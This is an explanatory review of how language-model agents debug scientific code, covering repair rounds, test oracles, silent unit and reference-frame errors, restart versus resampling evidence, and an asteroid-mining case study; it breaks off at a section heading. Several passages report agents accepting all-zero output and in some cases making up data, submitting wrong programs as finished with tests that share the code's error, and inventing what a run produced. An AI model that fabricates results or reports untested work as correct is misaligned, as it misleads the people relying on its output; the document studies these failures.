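# Self-debugging of scientific code by language-model agents: which errors repeated repair fixes and which persist

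## How an agent debugs its own program, and what scientific code adds

In self-debugging, a language model revises a program it has written in response to what happened when the program ran. A language model is a neural network that produces text, including code, from a written request. It cannot run code by itself, so surrounding software, called the harness, saves the code, runs it and returns the result to the model, which can then change the code for another run. A model in this loop is called an agent, and each cycle of running the program, reading the feedback and revising the code is a repair round.

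Self-debugging depends on some sign that the program is wrong. This is a particular weakness for physics and engineering code, because a program that mixes kilometres with metres or solves the wrong equation can run to the end and print a number without any such sign.

### The loop

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, writes the loop like this:

```
c_0 = M(p)
c_i = M(p, c_(i-1), e_(i-1))      for i = 1, 2, 3, ...
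```

Here `p` is the problem, `M` is the model, `c_0` is its first draft, and `e_(i-1)` is the feedback from running the previous version. In Arimbur's experiments, which used short Python exercises, the model first receives a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and returns code. The harness joins that code to the exercise's tests and runs both in an isolated process. The loop stops if every test passes. Otherwise, the harness sends the model the original problem, the last attempt and the error message. Arimbur allowed four repair rounds, while the limit was twenty in a study of an asteroid-mining program.

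According to *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025), most repair systems stop when the error message is empty or the agent has used up its budget of steps or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). In the paper's own debugging environment, a problem without tests counts as solved as soon as the code runs without an error message. This is a reasonable default for a general tool but a bad one for a simulation.

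Commercial agents follow the formula less strictly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness in OpenAI's Codex appends the output of every command to the prompt, so the model receives the full history of attempts, not just the latest one. When the history grows too long for the model to take in, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. The model's output determines when the loop stops, which happens once the model writes a message to the user instead of issuing another command. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) presents a stricter harness, SimpleAgent, which accepts a program only if it has been run and the latest run ended with exit code 0, meaning it finished normally.

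*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name "self-debugging" and the basic method. Earlier systems trained a separate model to repair code. Chen and colleagues did no further training and instead put worked examples of debugging in the model's prompt. In a full turn, the model generated a program, explained it in plain language, and then received or wrote a verdict on whether it was correct. The explanation step imitates "rubber duck debugging", in which programmers explain their code line by line to a toy duck until they notice the mistake.

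The researchers also varied how much the feedback contained. On translating programs from C++ to Python, GPT-4 began at 77.3% correct. Telling it only that the translation was wrong raised this to 80.9%, giving it the results of the failed tests raised it to 88.8%, and adding the model's own explanation raised it to 90.4%. When GPT-4 had to judge its own code without test runs, the best figure was 78.4%. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for current ones. The result that matters for scientific programs is that nearly all of the gain came from information the model could not produce by thinking about its own code.

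An agent can get more information than an error message provides. It can add print statements to see intermediate values or, as in the work of Yuan and colleagues, use a debugger to pause the program and read its variables. A second agent can also test the program and send comments.

### What comes back when a program is wrong

The following program computes how fast an object is moving when it hits the ground, ignoring air resistance:

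```python
g, h = 9.81, 20.0          # gravity in m/s², height of the drop in m
v = (2 * g * h) ** 0.5     # speed at the ground in m/s
print(v)
```

It prints 19.81 (to two decimals). Small changes to it produce very different feedback.

Suppose the second line has `height` where it should have `h`. The program crashes, and Python prints the line number and a message that the name `height` is not defined. A model can repair this error without knowing anything about falling objects.

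Suppose the second line lacks the factor of 2. The program now runs but prints 14.01. If the harness includes a test that checks for 19.81 for a drop of 20 metres, the test fails and the agent learns that the answer is wrong, but not which line is wrong or whether the error is in the formula or the inputs. Arimbur's models repaired about 45% of failures of this kind, compared with about 77% of undefined-name errors.

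**A run that exceeds its time.** Another way to get the speed is to follow the fall in steps of a thousandth of a second:

```python
g, v, y = 9.81, 0.0, 20.0
while y > 0: v += g * 0.001; y += v * 0.001
print(v)
```

The `y +=` should be `y -=`. As written, the object rises forever and the loop never ends, so the harness has to kill the program (Arimbur's did so after 15 seconds). The agent is told only that time ran out, as it would be if the program were correct but slow. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, reports cases of algorithms that were right in theory but converged too slowly or took too much memory for the machine they ran on.

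**A silent error.** Suppose the height came from a file in kilometres, so the first line of the original program has `h = 0.020`. The program prints 0.63 and exits normally, so `e`, in the notation above, is empty. Under the stopping rule that Yuan and colleagues describe, the loop then ends and the harness records a success.

The same mistake can fall under different headings among these four. The missing factor of 2 is a silent error unless somebody has supplied a test that fails because of it. The choice of library function can also change the heading. If the programmer measures height upwards and enters the drop as -20, `(2 * g * h) ** 0.5` returns a complex number in Python without an error, while `math.sqrt(2 * g * h)` stops with one.

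Silent errors can also be obvious. In a computational electrodynamics task in *PRBench*, an agent running on Codex wrote scripts that finished without error but output only zeros. The benchmark's report found that agents almost never reasoned back from such an anomaly to its cause. They typically accepted the output, and in the worst cases made up data. A person who saw a program give 0.63 metres per second, slower than walking pace, as the speed of a stone falling from a sixth-floor window would check the inputs. An agent can do the same, since it can read the printed value, but the loop doesn't require it to.

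### Test oracles

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour in the program under test. A crash is the easiest case, an "implicit" oracle, because it shows that something failed even when no one knows the right answer.

Two of their definitions help explain the problem with relying on the absence of error messages. An oracle is *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct, and *sound* if everything it accepts is correct. "The program ran without an error message" is nearly complete, since correct programs seldom crash, but it is far from sound.

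Programming exercises come with tests, but someone simulating a new turbine blade has none. In Arimbur's experiments, the tests that produced the feedback also judged the final program, so a program that passed them counted as correct. On one set of Python exercises, Chen and colleagues showed the model one test (the visible test) and kept back two more to judge the result (the hidden tests).

Testers often still have partial oracles, which are checks that settle some cases but not others. For example, quadrupling the height of a drop should double the final speed, and a tester can check that without knowing any speed in advance. This check catches a program that omits the square root, but it misses the kilometre error and the missing factor of 2 because neither changes the ratio between the two speeds.

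Current agents also write their own tests, but an agent can build the same misreading into both the code and the tests. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted as finished, and in 28.5% of them the tests shared an error or an unchecked assumption with the code. In one of these, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of a material that stiffens as it deforms, and used that misinterpretation both in the program and to work out the expected test results. The program passed its own tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

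### What scientific code adds

Scientific software was short of oracles long before language models. In *Testing Scientific Software*, Kanewala and Bieman (2018) reviewed 62 studies from before 2013 and listed the oracle problem among the main obstacles to testing scientific software. Scientists often write a program because they do not know the answer. The review describes faults that changed a program's output without crashing it and led to retractions of published papers. Some scientists thought they needed to change their physical model, then found that a small error in the code was the cause. In another case, several programs for geoscientists gave reasonable but essentially different results.

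Scientific code can also contain unit errors. A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, time or a combination of them, and a unit is a fixed amount of that quantity used to measure it. The metre and the kilometre are different units of the same dimension, length. For the falling object, `g` has the dimension length over time squared and `h` has the dimension length, so the square root of their product has the dimension length over time, which is correct for a speed. This check passes whether `h` is in metres or kilometres, so finding the kilometre error requires tracking units as well. The error is also hard to recognise from the output, because the square root turns a factor of 1,000 in the height into a factor of about 32 in the speed, which does not look like a missed unit conversion.

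Different quantities can have the same dimensions. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) notes that the density of a substance and the concentration of one component in a mixture are both a mass divided by a volume. It also gives the example of a pendulum whose period is the square root of its length times a factor that depends on local gravity and has its own dimension. Code contains many such factors. A programmer might shorten the second line of the example to `v = 4.43 * h ** 0.5`, which is correct for metres and seconds on Earth, but the line doesn't show that it is limited to those units and that location.

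Unit tracking cannot detect errors in the reference frame. If the object falls 20 metres on a hillside 500 metres above sea level, and the program uses its starting altitude of 520 metres as `h`, it prints 101.0. The units are all correct, but `h` is measured from sea level instead of from the hillside.

Numerical approximation complicates testing. With its sign corrected, the stepping program above prints 19.806 where the exact formula gives 19.809, and with steps of a tenth of a second it prints 19.62. Neither result is a bug in the usual sense, so someone has to choose a tolerance for the test. If the tolerance is too tight, the test rejects correct programs. Hamdi and colleagues found the opposite mistake in a test that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote for a vibrating structure. The tolerance was larger than the movement the structure should have made, so a program returning zero would have passed.

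Scientific programs also depend on specialist libraries, each with its own names and conventions. In *Chain of Unit-Physics*, Sharma and Raman (2025) asked several models and agents from late 2025 to compute how long a hydrogen mixture takes to ignite, using the chemistry library Cantera but writing the time-stepping themselves. None succeeded. ChatGPT and Codex each used a name that Cantera does not have for a property. The program by Claude Sonnet 4.5 drove the temperature to about -56,000, a numerical failure that came to light only because Cantera checks temperatures and raised an error. Sharma and Raman also found that the models were wrong about what ignition delay time is, an error that did not stop any code from running.

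More elaborate simulations offer more ways for code to run cleanly but get the physics wrong. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) lists the choices a newcomer must make to model heat, flow and chemical reactions together: the governing equations, the way of dividing space and time into steps, the solver settings and the boundary conditions. Any of these choices can cause this failure. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* that users nevertheless tend to accept a language model's code once it runs.

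### The question

The formula suggests, as a first guess, that another round should help when `e` contains something that points to the fault, and that an agent with an empty `e` has to find the fault unprompted. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) had models write solvers for quantum problems, and its results fit this guess. Feedback from runs helped mostly with syntax and with getting pieces of code to work together. With more capable models, the main difficulty moved from code that would not run to code that ran but was scientifically wrong.

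Newer agents do repair some scientific errors that no one pointed out to them. Hamdi and colleagues gave six models from 2026 a set of 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method that computes how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. They compared single attempts, in which the model couldn't run anything, with work in a harness called SimpleAgent, where the agent had to devise its own tests. The success rate was higher with SimpleAgent in 41 of the 102 model-task pairs and lower in 12. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the six in single attempts, went from 32.9% of attempts correct to 65.9%. However, across SimpleAgent and a second harness, about a quarter of the programs that the agents submitted as finished were wrong.

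## Deciding how many repair rounds to run

Anyone who runs a self-debugging agent has to limit the number of repair rounds, if only because some programs never get fixed. In most experiments up to late 2026, the majority of successful repairs came in the first two to four rounds. The evidence on why later rounds do so little is much less consistent. The reason matters when a program still fails, because it affects whether the user should let the agent continue, discard the program and ask for a new one, or give the agent better feedback.

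### Four rounds on short exercises

Arimbur tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 (four Llama models, Qwen3 32B and two versions of Gemini 2.5) on two sets of short Python exercises, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP. Up to four repair rounds raised the share of solved problems by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, depending on the model. Even the small Llama 3.1 8B improved on both sets, whereas Olausson and colleagues found that weaker models from 2022 and 2023 often gained nothing from self-repair. The first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of each model's gain.

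The repair rate depended heavily on the kind of error. On HumanEval it was 77% for undefined names, about 66% for syntax errors, and 45% for failed assertions (wrong answers caught by a test). Failed assertions were the most common failure in the first drafts, and of the errors in these exercises they most closely resemble the mistakes that matter in scientific code.

Percentages of a whole benchmark make it hard to see how much another repair round helps a program that is still failing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the largest gain on HumanEval, is a useful example. Its first drafts failed on 44 of the 164 problems.

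| Repair round | Failing before the round | Repaired | Share of failing programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 16 | 36% |
| 2 | 28 | 6 | 21% |
| 3 | 22 | 5 | 23% |
| 4 | 17 | 1 | 6% |

Sixteen programs were still wrong at the end. If the model had kept repairing 36% of the remaining faulty programs each round, about 7 would have been left, since 44 × (28/44)⁴ ≈ 7.2.

The last row is uncertain because the numbers are small. Even if the repair rate held steady at 21%, a round would produce one repair or none out of 17 about one time in ten. The repair rate in the first row may also be too high, because Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes mixed its reasoning into its answer and Arimbur's harness could not extract the code properly. A second try may fix that more easily than a real bug.

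### Why the rate falls

A falling repair rate is weak evidence that the model gets worse at repair in later rounds. The model may still get worse, perhaps because it keeps returning to a bad idea.

Suppose there are 100 failing programs. In 60 of them the fault is easy, and the model has a 0.6 probability of repairing it in any given round. In the other 40 the fault is hard and the probability is 0.05. These probabilities never change. The expected results are:

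| Repair round | Easy faults left before the round | Hard faults left before the round | Repairs | Share of failing programs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 38.0 | 38% |
| 2 | 24 | 38 | 16.3 | 26% |
| 3 | 9.6 | 36.1 | 7.6 | 17% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 34.3 | 4.0 | 11% |

About 34 programs still fail after four rounds. If each round had fixed 38% of the programs still failing, about 15 would remain. The model is exactly as good at repair in the fourth round as in the first, but by then it has fixed the easy programs, and almost all the remaining ones are hard.

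Real bugs do differ this much in how easy they are to fix. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs in open-source Python projects. They retried each one five times, with a different amount of information about the failure each time. No retry succeeded for 63 of the failures, and all five succeeded for 17. If every failure had been equally easy to fix, the expected numbers would be about 19 and 1, based on the success rates of the five conditions. Every retry started from the original code, so the gap can't come from the model getting worse over a long conversation.

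Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to five passes at buggy programs they had failed to fix in one. Most of the successful repairs came within two passes. The researchers concluded that the remaining problems were not harder and that the model's own reasoning had become the obstacle. The flattening after two passes can't establish this, since the calculation above produces the same pattern from harder problems alone. Better evidence is that the models returned to the same places in the code and made similar changes. Higher reasoning settings also failed to raise the ceiling on repairs, although the researchers tested this on only 100 problems.

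Agents can get stuck repeating the same answer. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each token, and at temperature 0, which Arimbur used for repair, the model always picks the most likely one. Arimbur's repair prompts include only the latest attempt, so a model that returns its program unchanged will get the same prompt again and give the same answer in every later round, apart from small irregularities in the service that runs the model. More rounds are then useless, even if the fault is repairable.

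### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fitted a curve to the falling rate and used it to decide when to start again. The appendix to *The Debugging Decay Index* defines effectiveness at an attempt as the number of problems solved at that attempt divided by the number still unsolved before it, which is the same share as in the tables above. The curve and the stopping point are:

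```
E(t) = E_0 · e^(-λt)
t_θ  = ln(100 / (100 - θ)) / λ        (rounded up)
```

`E_0` is the share of problems that the first draft solves, `λ` is how fast effectiveness declines, and `θ` is the percentage of the starting effectiveness that the user is willing to lose. Qwen2.5-Coder had a `λ` of 0.46, so it lost half its effectiveness after 1.5 attempts and 80% after 3.5, which round up to 2 and 4. The full index consists of `E_0`, `λ`, `t_θ` and a measure of how well the curve fits.

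The curve fit 13 of the 18 models very well and three poorly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all 164 HumanEval problems in about two attempts, which left too few points to fit a curve.

When the agent reaches `t_θ`, the restart rule clears the conversation and sends only the original problem. Adnan and Kuhn kept the total at six attempts, with or without restarts. With `θ` at 50, seven of nine models solved more problems than without restarts, and the other two each solved one fewer. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3% and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. With `θ` at 80, all nine improved, some only slightly.

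These results are better evidence for restarting than the curve is. The repair rates in the two-group example (38%, 26%, 17%, 11%) lie almost exactly on an exponential curve with a `λ` of about 0.43. Counting the first repair round as attempt 0, the model would restart at attempt 2 under the rule with `θ` at 50, but restarting would gain nothing because each program's chance of repair is fixed. The index can't be used to distinguish a model that is stuck from one that has run out of easy problems, so someone has to try a restart to find out.

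Another problem is that `E_0` measures how well the model writes code, while the later points measure how well it repairs code. A model that solves 90% of problems at the first attempt and then repairs 45% of the remaining failures in every round would appear to lose half its effectiveness immediately, even though its repair rate is constant.

### More rounds or more information

Newer studies allow more rounds. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested three low-cost models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o mini) in four existing coding tools and a simple chat-style loop, allowing up to ten repairs. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages. Most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs, and improvements fell to almost nothing soon after the fifth to seventh.

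Kiecker and colleagues report each round's gain as a percentage of the problems already solved, so the gain shrinks partly because more problems have been solved. If 95 of 100 problems are solved and the next round solves one more, the gain is about 1%, but the round has repaired a fifth of the programs that were still failing. The share of failing programs repaired is more relevant to a user with one program that keeps failing.

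They ran a tool called OpenCodeInterpreter with the tests in the opening prompt and again without them. The first repair raised the number of solved problems by 4.6% with the tests and by 871% without them, and after that the two versions behaved much alike. Most of the 871% gain must have come from information about what the tests required, which the first round often supplies.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for late-2026 models. Its agents worked through series of requests for changes to real Python projects, and hidden tests checked each change after the agent submitted it as finished. When GPT-5.6 submitted a wrong change, the harness reported only that verification had failed, and did so again after each unsuccessful repair, for up to eight rounds. GPT-5.6 had repaired 30% of 939 wrong changes after one round, 48% after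 four and 54% after eight. Kimi K3's repair rates after the same numbers of rounds were 31%, 53% and 59%.

In eight successive rounds, GPT-5.6 repaired roughly 30%, 12%, 10%, 6%, 4%, 5%, 2% and 2% of the changes that were still wrong at the start of each round. A constant rate of 30% would have left 6% of the changes unrepaired, but 46% remained. These rates aren't comparable with Arimbur's, because the agent had already checked and accepted every change before the repair rounds began. The median successful repair took 16.5 calls to the model, while the median unrepaired change took 78.

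When the message named the failing tests, GPT-5.6 repaired 46% of the changes in a single round, slightly more than three rounds of bare rejection had achieved. The difference was larger for two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which began each repair in a new conversation:

| Share of wrong changes repaired | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| One round, bare rejection | 16.8% | 12.6% |
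| Four rounds, bare rejection | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| One round, failing tests named | 44.5% | 37.1% |

Agents were more likely to break a previously passing test when the feedback named the tests. This happened in about 12% of rounds for both models, compared with 7.2% and 4.9% of rounds with a bare rejection. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the increase to the agents changing more code.

Showing an agent specific errors helps more than telling it how many it made. *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) tested this on 30 tasks that required a regular expression, a pattern that should match some pieces of text and reject others. Within four turns, the agent solved 27 tasks when it was shown examples of text that the pattern had wrongly matched or missed, 7 when it was told only the number of failures, and 8 when it was given a general request to correct the pattern.

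Sometimes the agent needs information that the test results don't contain. *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on adding error handling to existing code, with up to four repair rounds. Most of the successful repairs came in the first round. On a measure that allows five tries per task, the repair loop reached 84.5%, and the same loop with more information about the surrounding code reached 96.2%. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know which convention a data file uses won't find out by running the same test again.

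Three or four rounds with the same kind of feedback is therefore a reasonable limit for ordinary code. After that, adding a failing value or a missing fact to the feedback usually helps more than repeating that the program is wrong.

### Repair or resampling

The alternative to repair is resampling, in which the harness discards the failed program and the model writes a new one. A repair loop makes several attempts, so some of its successes may come from the extra attempts rather than the feedback.

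Arimbur compared the two on HumanEval with five attempts each:

| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Tokens, repair | Tokens, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes a better choice than resampling as models get more capable, and that it always uses fewer tokens. Arimbur acknowledges that the first conclusion is confounded, because repair ran at temperature 0 and resampling at 0.8. The two methods therefore differed in randomness as well as feedback, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

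The token comparison also seems unfair to resampling. The repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, but the resampling totals appear to cover five programs for every problem, including those that the first program solved. With resampling, Llama 3.3 70B used 231,000 tokens for 820 programs, or about 280 per program. If resampling had also stopped at the first success, and 28 first programs had failed as in the repair run, it would have needed at most 276 programs, or about 78,000 tokens, which is less than repair used.

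In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) removed the temperature confound by running every retry at a temperature of 0.8. Three small Qwen2.5-Coder models were given up to eight retries per task on 378 MBPP tasks with extra tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.9% of the tasks by resampling and 68.8% by repair with the real test output. The 3-billion model solved 77.8% and 73.5%, and the 7-billion model solved 82.0% and 81.0%. Resampling also used fewer tokens at every size.

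Compared with no retries at all, repair had seemed to gain the smallest model 12.2 points. Resampling gained it more.

Verma's explanation is that including the failed program in the prompt hurts retries because of anchoring, a tendency to stay close to that program. With the failed program included, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Giving these models the test output made no measurable difference compared with telling them only that the program was wrong. Including the failed program did less harm as first drafts got better, and two DeepSeek models fitted the same trend. The harm may well be negligible for a strong model, but Verma tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

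In one experiment, test results helped even smaller models, but only enough for repair to match resampling. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, took 290 cases in which a model of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters had failed eight times, and allowed four more attempts with each method. Resampling solved 26 cases, as did showing the model its failed program with facts from the test run. Showing the failed program alone solved only 8.

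Ye and colleagues report the closest equal-cost comparison for a 2026 model. When GPT-5.4 mini retried with no record of the earlier failure, it fixed 29.8% of the failed attempts at about 2.1 cents each. When it retried with a transcript of the failure, it fixed 39.2% at about 2.5 cents each. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two methods produced a similar number of repairs per dollar. Some of the apparent gain disappeared when the researchers ran each project's full test suite, because retries given earlier test output more often broke something else.

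A user with a small local model has good reason to resample. For stronger models, the evidence doesn't show whether resampling or repair works better, so a few repairs followed by a restart seems sensible. The restart should discard the code as well as the conversation. When Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same broken code in a new conversation, without telling them that anything had failed, the new conversation did not help.

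The agent's recent attempts can also indicate when to switch. *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging programs that run on graphics processors, lists four signs of a stalled loop:

- the model resubmits its last program unchanged
- it returns to an earlier program that had already failed
- it alternates between kinds of failure
- it stays on the same concrete bug

A harness can easily detect the first two, and they are hard to dispute. The third is less reliable. In one of Arimbur's cases, Llama 4 Scout went from a type error to a failed assertion and back to a type error, then solved the problem on the next attempt.

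### When the tests are missing

Most of these experiments had tests, written in advance, that could identify a correct program. In many of them, including Arimbur's, the agent got its feedback from the same tests that decided its score. This was also true in *SAFEdit* (Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues, 2026), which reports that up to three repair rounds added 17.4 percentage points to the success rate of a code-editing system. Without such tests, nothing signals a silent error, so the loop stops after the first draft however many rounds are allowed. Resampling doesn't avoid this, because the user still needs a way to know that the first program is wrong and which of the later ones to keep.

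Late-2026 agents find some of their mistakes without being told, but far fewer than when they are told. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten models a series of requests. When the models received no message about failures, they repaired between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests by the next request. When they received a single message that verification had failed and had one round to respond, they repaired between 28% and 60%.

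Scientific feedback can also be wrong, such as when a tolerance is too tight and rejects a correct result. Cuadron and Gupta simulated this by rejecting correct work at random. When the original conversation continued, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra broke the program in fewer than 2% of these needless rounds. When each needless round began in a new conversation and the harness rejected one in ten correct submissions, five models broke a passing test in 3.5% to 11.4% of those rounds. A high round limit is therefore riskier when the check is unreliable, particularly if the agent no longer has a record of why it wrote the code that way.

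For ordinary software, running the code may matter less than one would expect. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) found that forbidding Claude Code to execute anything lowered its repair success rate by only 1 to 3 percentage points and cut its token use by 56% to 62%. A strong model can evidently find many ordinary bugs by reading. The result is a poor guide to simulations, where an implausible temperature or a drifting total energy may only become visible after a run.

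Arimbur's programs were single functions, so each extra round used only a few hundred tokens and almost no time, whereas four repair rounds on a simulation that takes six hours to run would take a day. Repair also left many more problems unsolved when the problems were harder. In a small trial on 50 competitive programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from solving 0% to 16% with four repair rounds, and the other three models finished between 10% and 14%.

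## Twenty rounds of debugging on an asteroid-mining program

In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, Del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to plan how a fleet of ships would mine asteroids, a far larger problem that takes teams of aerospace engineers about four weeks. The agent could debug each draft of its program up to 20 times, but it never produced a valid plan. The researchers concluded that current models understand such problems well enough but fail at implementation, a conclusion their data only partly support.

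### The asteroid-mining problem

The problem comes from the Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition (GTOC), which the European Space Agency (ESA) started in 2005. In the twelfth edition, held in 2023, ships launch from Earth and choose their targets from a list of 60,000 asteroids. A ship drops off a miner on an asteroid, where it extracts 10 kg of material a year. The same ship or another one collects the material at least a year later. Everything must happen between the start of 2035 and the start of 2050, and in del Campo's version the score is the total mass that reaches Earth.

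The number of ships allowed, `N`, depends on the average mass that each ship brings back, `M̄`, in kilograms:

```
N ≤ min(100, 2 · e^(0.004 · M̄))
```

The winning team, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), averaged 719.8 kg per ship, according to ESA's *GTOC 12*, the official summary of the competition. The formula allows 35.6 ships at that average, and the team used 35 to collect 25,192.7 kg from 313 asteroids. A valid entry needs only one ship that leaves a miner on one asteroid, waits a year and brings home 10 kg, on a trajectory that obeys the rules.

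The trajectory is hard to get right because the engines are weak. Their maximum thrust of 0.6 newtons changes the speed of a 3,000 kg ship by about 17 metres per second per day, so a change of one kilometre per second takes about two months. The ship must match the asteroid's position to within 1,000 km and its velocity to within one metre per second. The position tolerance is very tight compared with Earth's distance from the Sun, which is about 150 million km.

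A common way to get a first estimate is to solve Lambert's problem, which means finding the orbit that joins two positions in a given time of flight. Suppose a ship should leave Earth on a certain date and reach an asteroid 300 days later. The program calculates where Earth will be at departure and where the asteroid will be at arrival. A Lambert solver then returns the velocity the ship needs at each end if only the Sun's gravity acts on it in between. Subtracting Earth's velocity from the first and the asteroid's velocity from the second gives the changes in velocity the journey requires. Several orbits can meet the same conditions, as *Constrained Diffusion for Data-Scarce Orbital Monte Carlo in Constellation Tasking* (2026) notes, so the program may have to choose between them.

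The Lambert estimate assumes that the ship can change its velocity instantly at both ends. A GTOC 12 ship can't do that at an asteroid, so the program still has to turn the estimate into months of low thrust. Holt, Parigini and colleagues (2024) describe in *GTOC 12* how their team, TheAntipodes, selected subsets of the asteroids and then built chains of visits with beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial routes at each step. The team optimised the low-thrust trajectories last. Two of its members also worked on del Campo's study.

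### The agent and the validator

Del Campo and colleagues built their test on MLE-bench, an OpenAI benchmark in which agents enter machine-learning competitions. The agent wrote a Python script that had to produce a text file with the position, velocity, thrust and mass of every ship. The official GTOC 12 validator recalculated each ship's motion from one event to the next, and the harness passed the validator's error messages back to the agent.

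The validator is an unusually good test oracle for scientific code because it checks the physics, not just whether the program ran. But it needs a finished file, so if a program crashes or runs out of time before writing one, the validator can't give the agent any feedback on its physics.

The agent was a modified version of AIDE (Agent for Iterative Data-science Exploration). The loop described earlier follows a single line of revisions, whereas AIDE builds a tree in which each node is a complete version of the program. AIDE runs each version, reads the errors or the score, and creates new branches with repairs or improvements. It generally expands the most promising node first, so it can abandon a bad line of repairs and return to an earlier version. No program in this study scored a point, so AIDE couldn't use the validator's score to tell which version was most promising.

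Some of the early failures came from a bug in the harness. It stopped the output of one run from reaching later nodes, and the model made up what had happened when its code ran. The researchers fixed the bug before the main experiments. They also replaced AIDE's instructions about training models with instructions for a spacecraft engineer.

The prompt printed in the study gave the agent ten hours and 50 steps, and required a "full, non-naive" pipeline from the start. A competent engineer might instead start with one ship and one asteroid, produce a valid file, and add to it. Del Campo and colleagues report no experiment in which they told the agent to work this way, so we don't know whether the agent, which failed at the full task, could have managed the smaller one.

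### What went wrong over 20 attempts

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, wrote 100 first drafts. In the first phase, the agent had up to five debugging attempts on each of 50 drafts. Most of the errors were superficial, such as bad indentation and calls to library functions that don't exist. In the second phase, the researchers allowed up to 20 attempts on each of the 20 best drafts. They then reviewed the results by hand and identified five recurring patterns.

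The agent often wrote algorithms that needed too much time or memory. With 60,000 asteroids, there are 3.6 billion ordered pairs. If a program estimated each transfer in a tenth of a millisecond, checking every pair for just one departure date and one flight time would take 100 hours, ten times the limit. The agent tended to keep this kind of exhaustive search instead of simplifying the problem.

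The agent also made several unrelated changes in one attempt when the validator or Python had reported only one error. This often caused regressions, with one repair introducing several new bugs. The researchers instructed the agent to fix one error at a time.

A stranger failure was that the agent's programs kept adding an empty line at the end of the solution file, which crashed the validator. The model often failed to remove it even after repeated error messages. This error has nothing to do with orbital mechanics. The harness could have removed the line automatically, as it already corrected another common Python mistake, and the agent could have used those attempts for something else.

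Del Campo and colleagues judged mismatched units and reference frames to be the most serious and widespread problem. The agent mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, and used values from libraries without converting them. The task makes such mistakes easy. The asteroid file gives orbit sizes in astronomical units (AU, roughly the distance from Earth to the Sun), while the planet table gives them in kilometres. Velocities are in kilometres per second, but dividing a thrust in newtons by a mass in kilograms gives an acceleration in metres per second squared. The agent's folder also contained a JPL file of planetary positions, even though the problem already specified each planet's orbit.

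The last pattern was changing parameters blindly. When a Lambert solver found no solution, the agent rarely printed the values it had passed to the solver. In the researchers' example, the positions were in AU but the solver required kilometres, and the agent responded by widening the range of launch dates. Changing the dates can't fix a unit error, so the agent could keep widening the range until it ran out of attempts.

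The study gives no counts for these patterns, and they overlap. The Lambert example is both a unit error and a blind parameter change. "Most widespread" is therefore the judgment of people who read the logs, and it does not show whether unit errors caused 30% of the failures or 80%.

The number of attempts is also unclear. Twenty drafts with up to 20 attempts each make at most 400, but the researchers say they analysed more than 600 iterations in the second phase. They may have counted both phases, which together allow at most 50 × 5 + 20 × 20 = 650 attempts. If so, nearly every draft used all its allowed attempts.

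No draft passed, and the study doesn't report how many individual bugs each round fixed, so the results can't show whether the agent was still making progress at the twentieth attempt or had stopped after the third. Twenty drafts are also a small sample. If the drafts had been independent and each had a 14% chance of ending up valid, all 20 would still have failed about one time in twenty.

The researchers say that warning the model about its common errors was "extremely useful", but they give no figures. The printed prompt includes warnings about units and the empty line. It is unclear whether the agent had these warnings during the two debugging phases. If it did, both errors persisted despite them.

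### Was the strategy sound?

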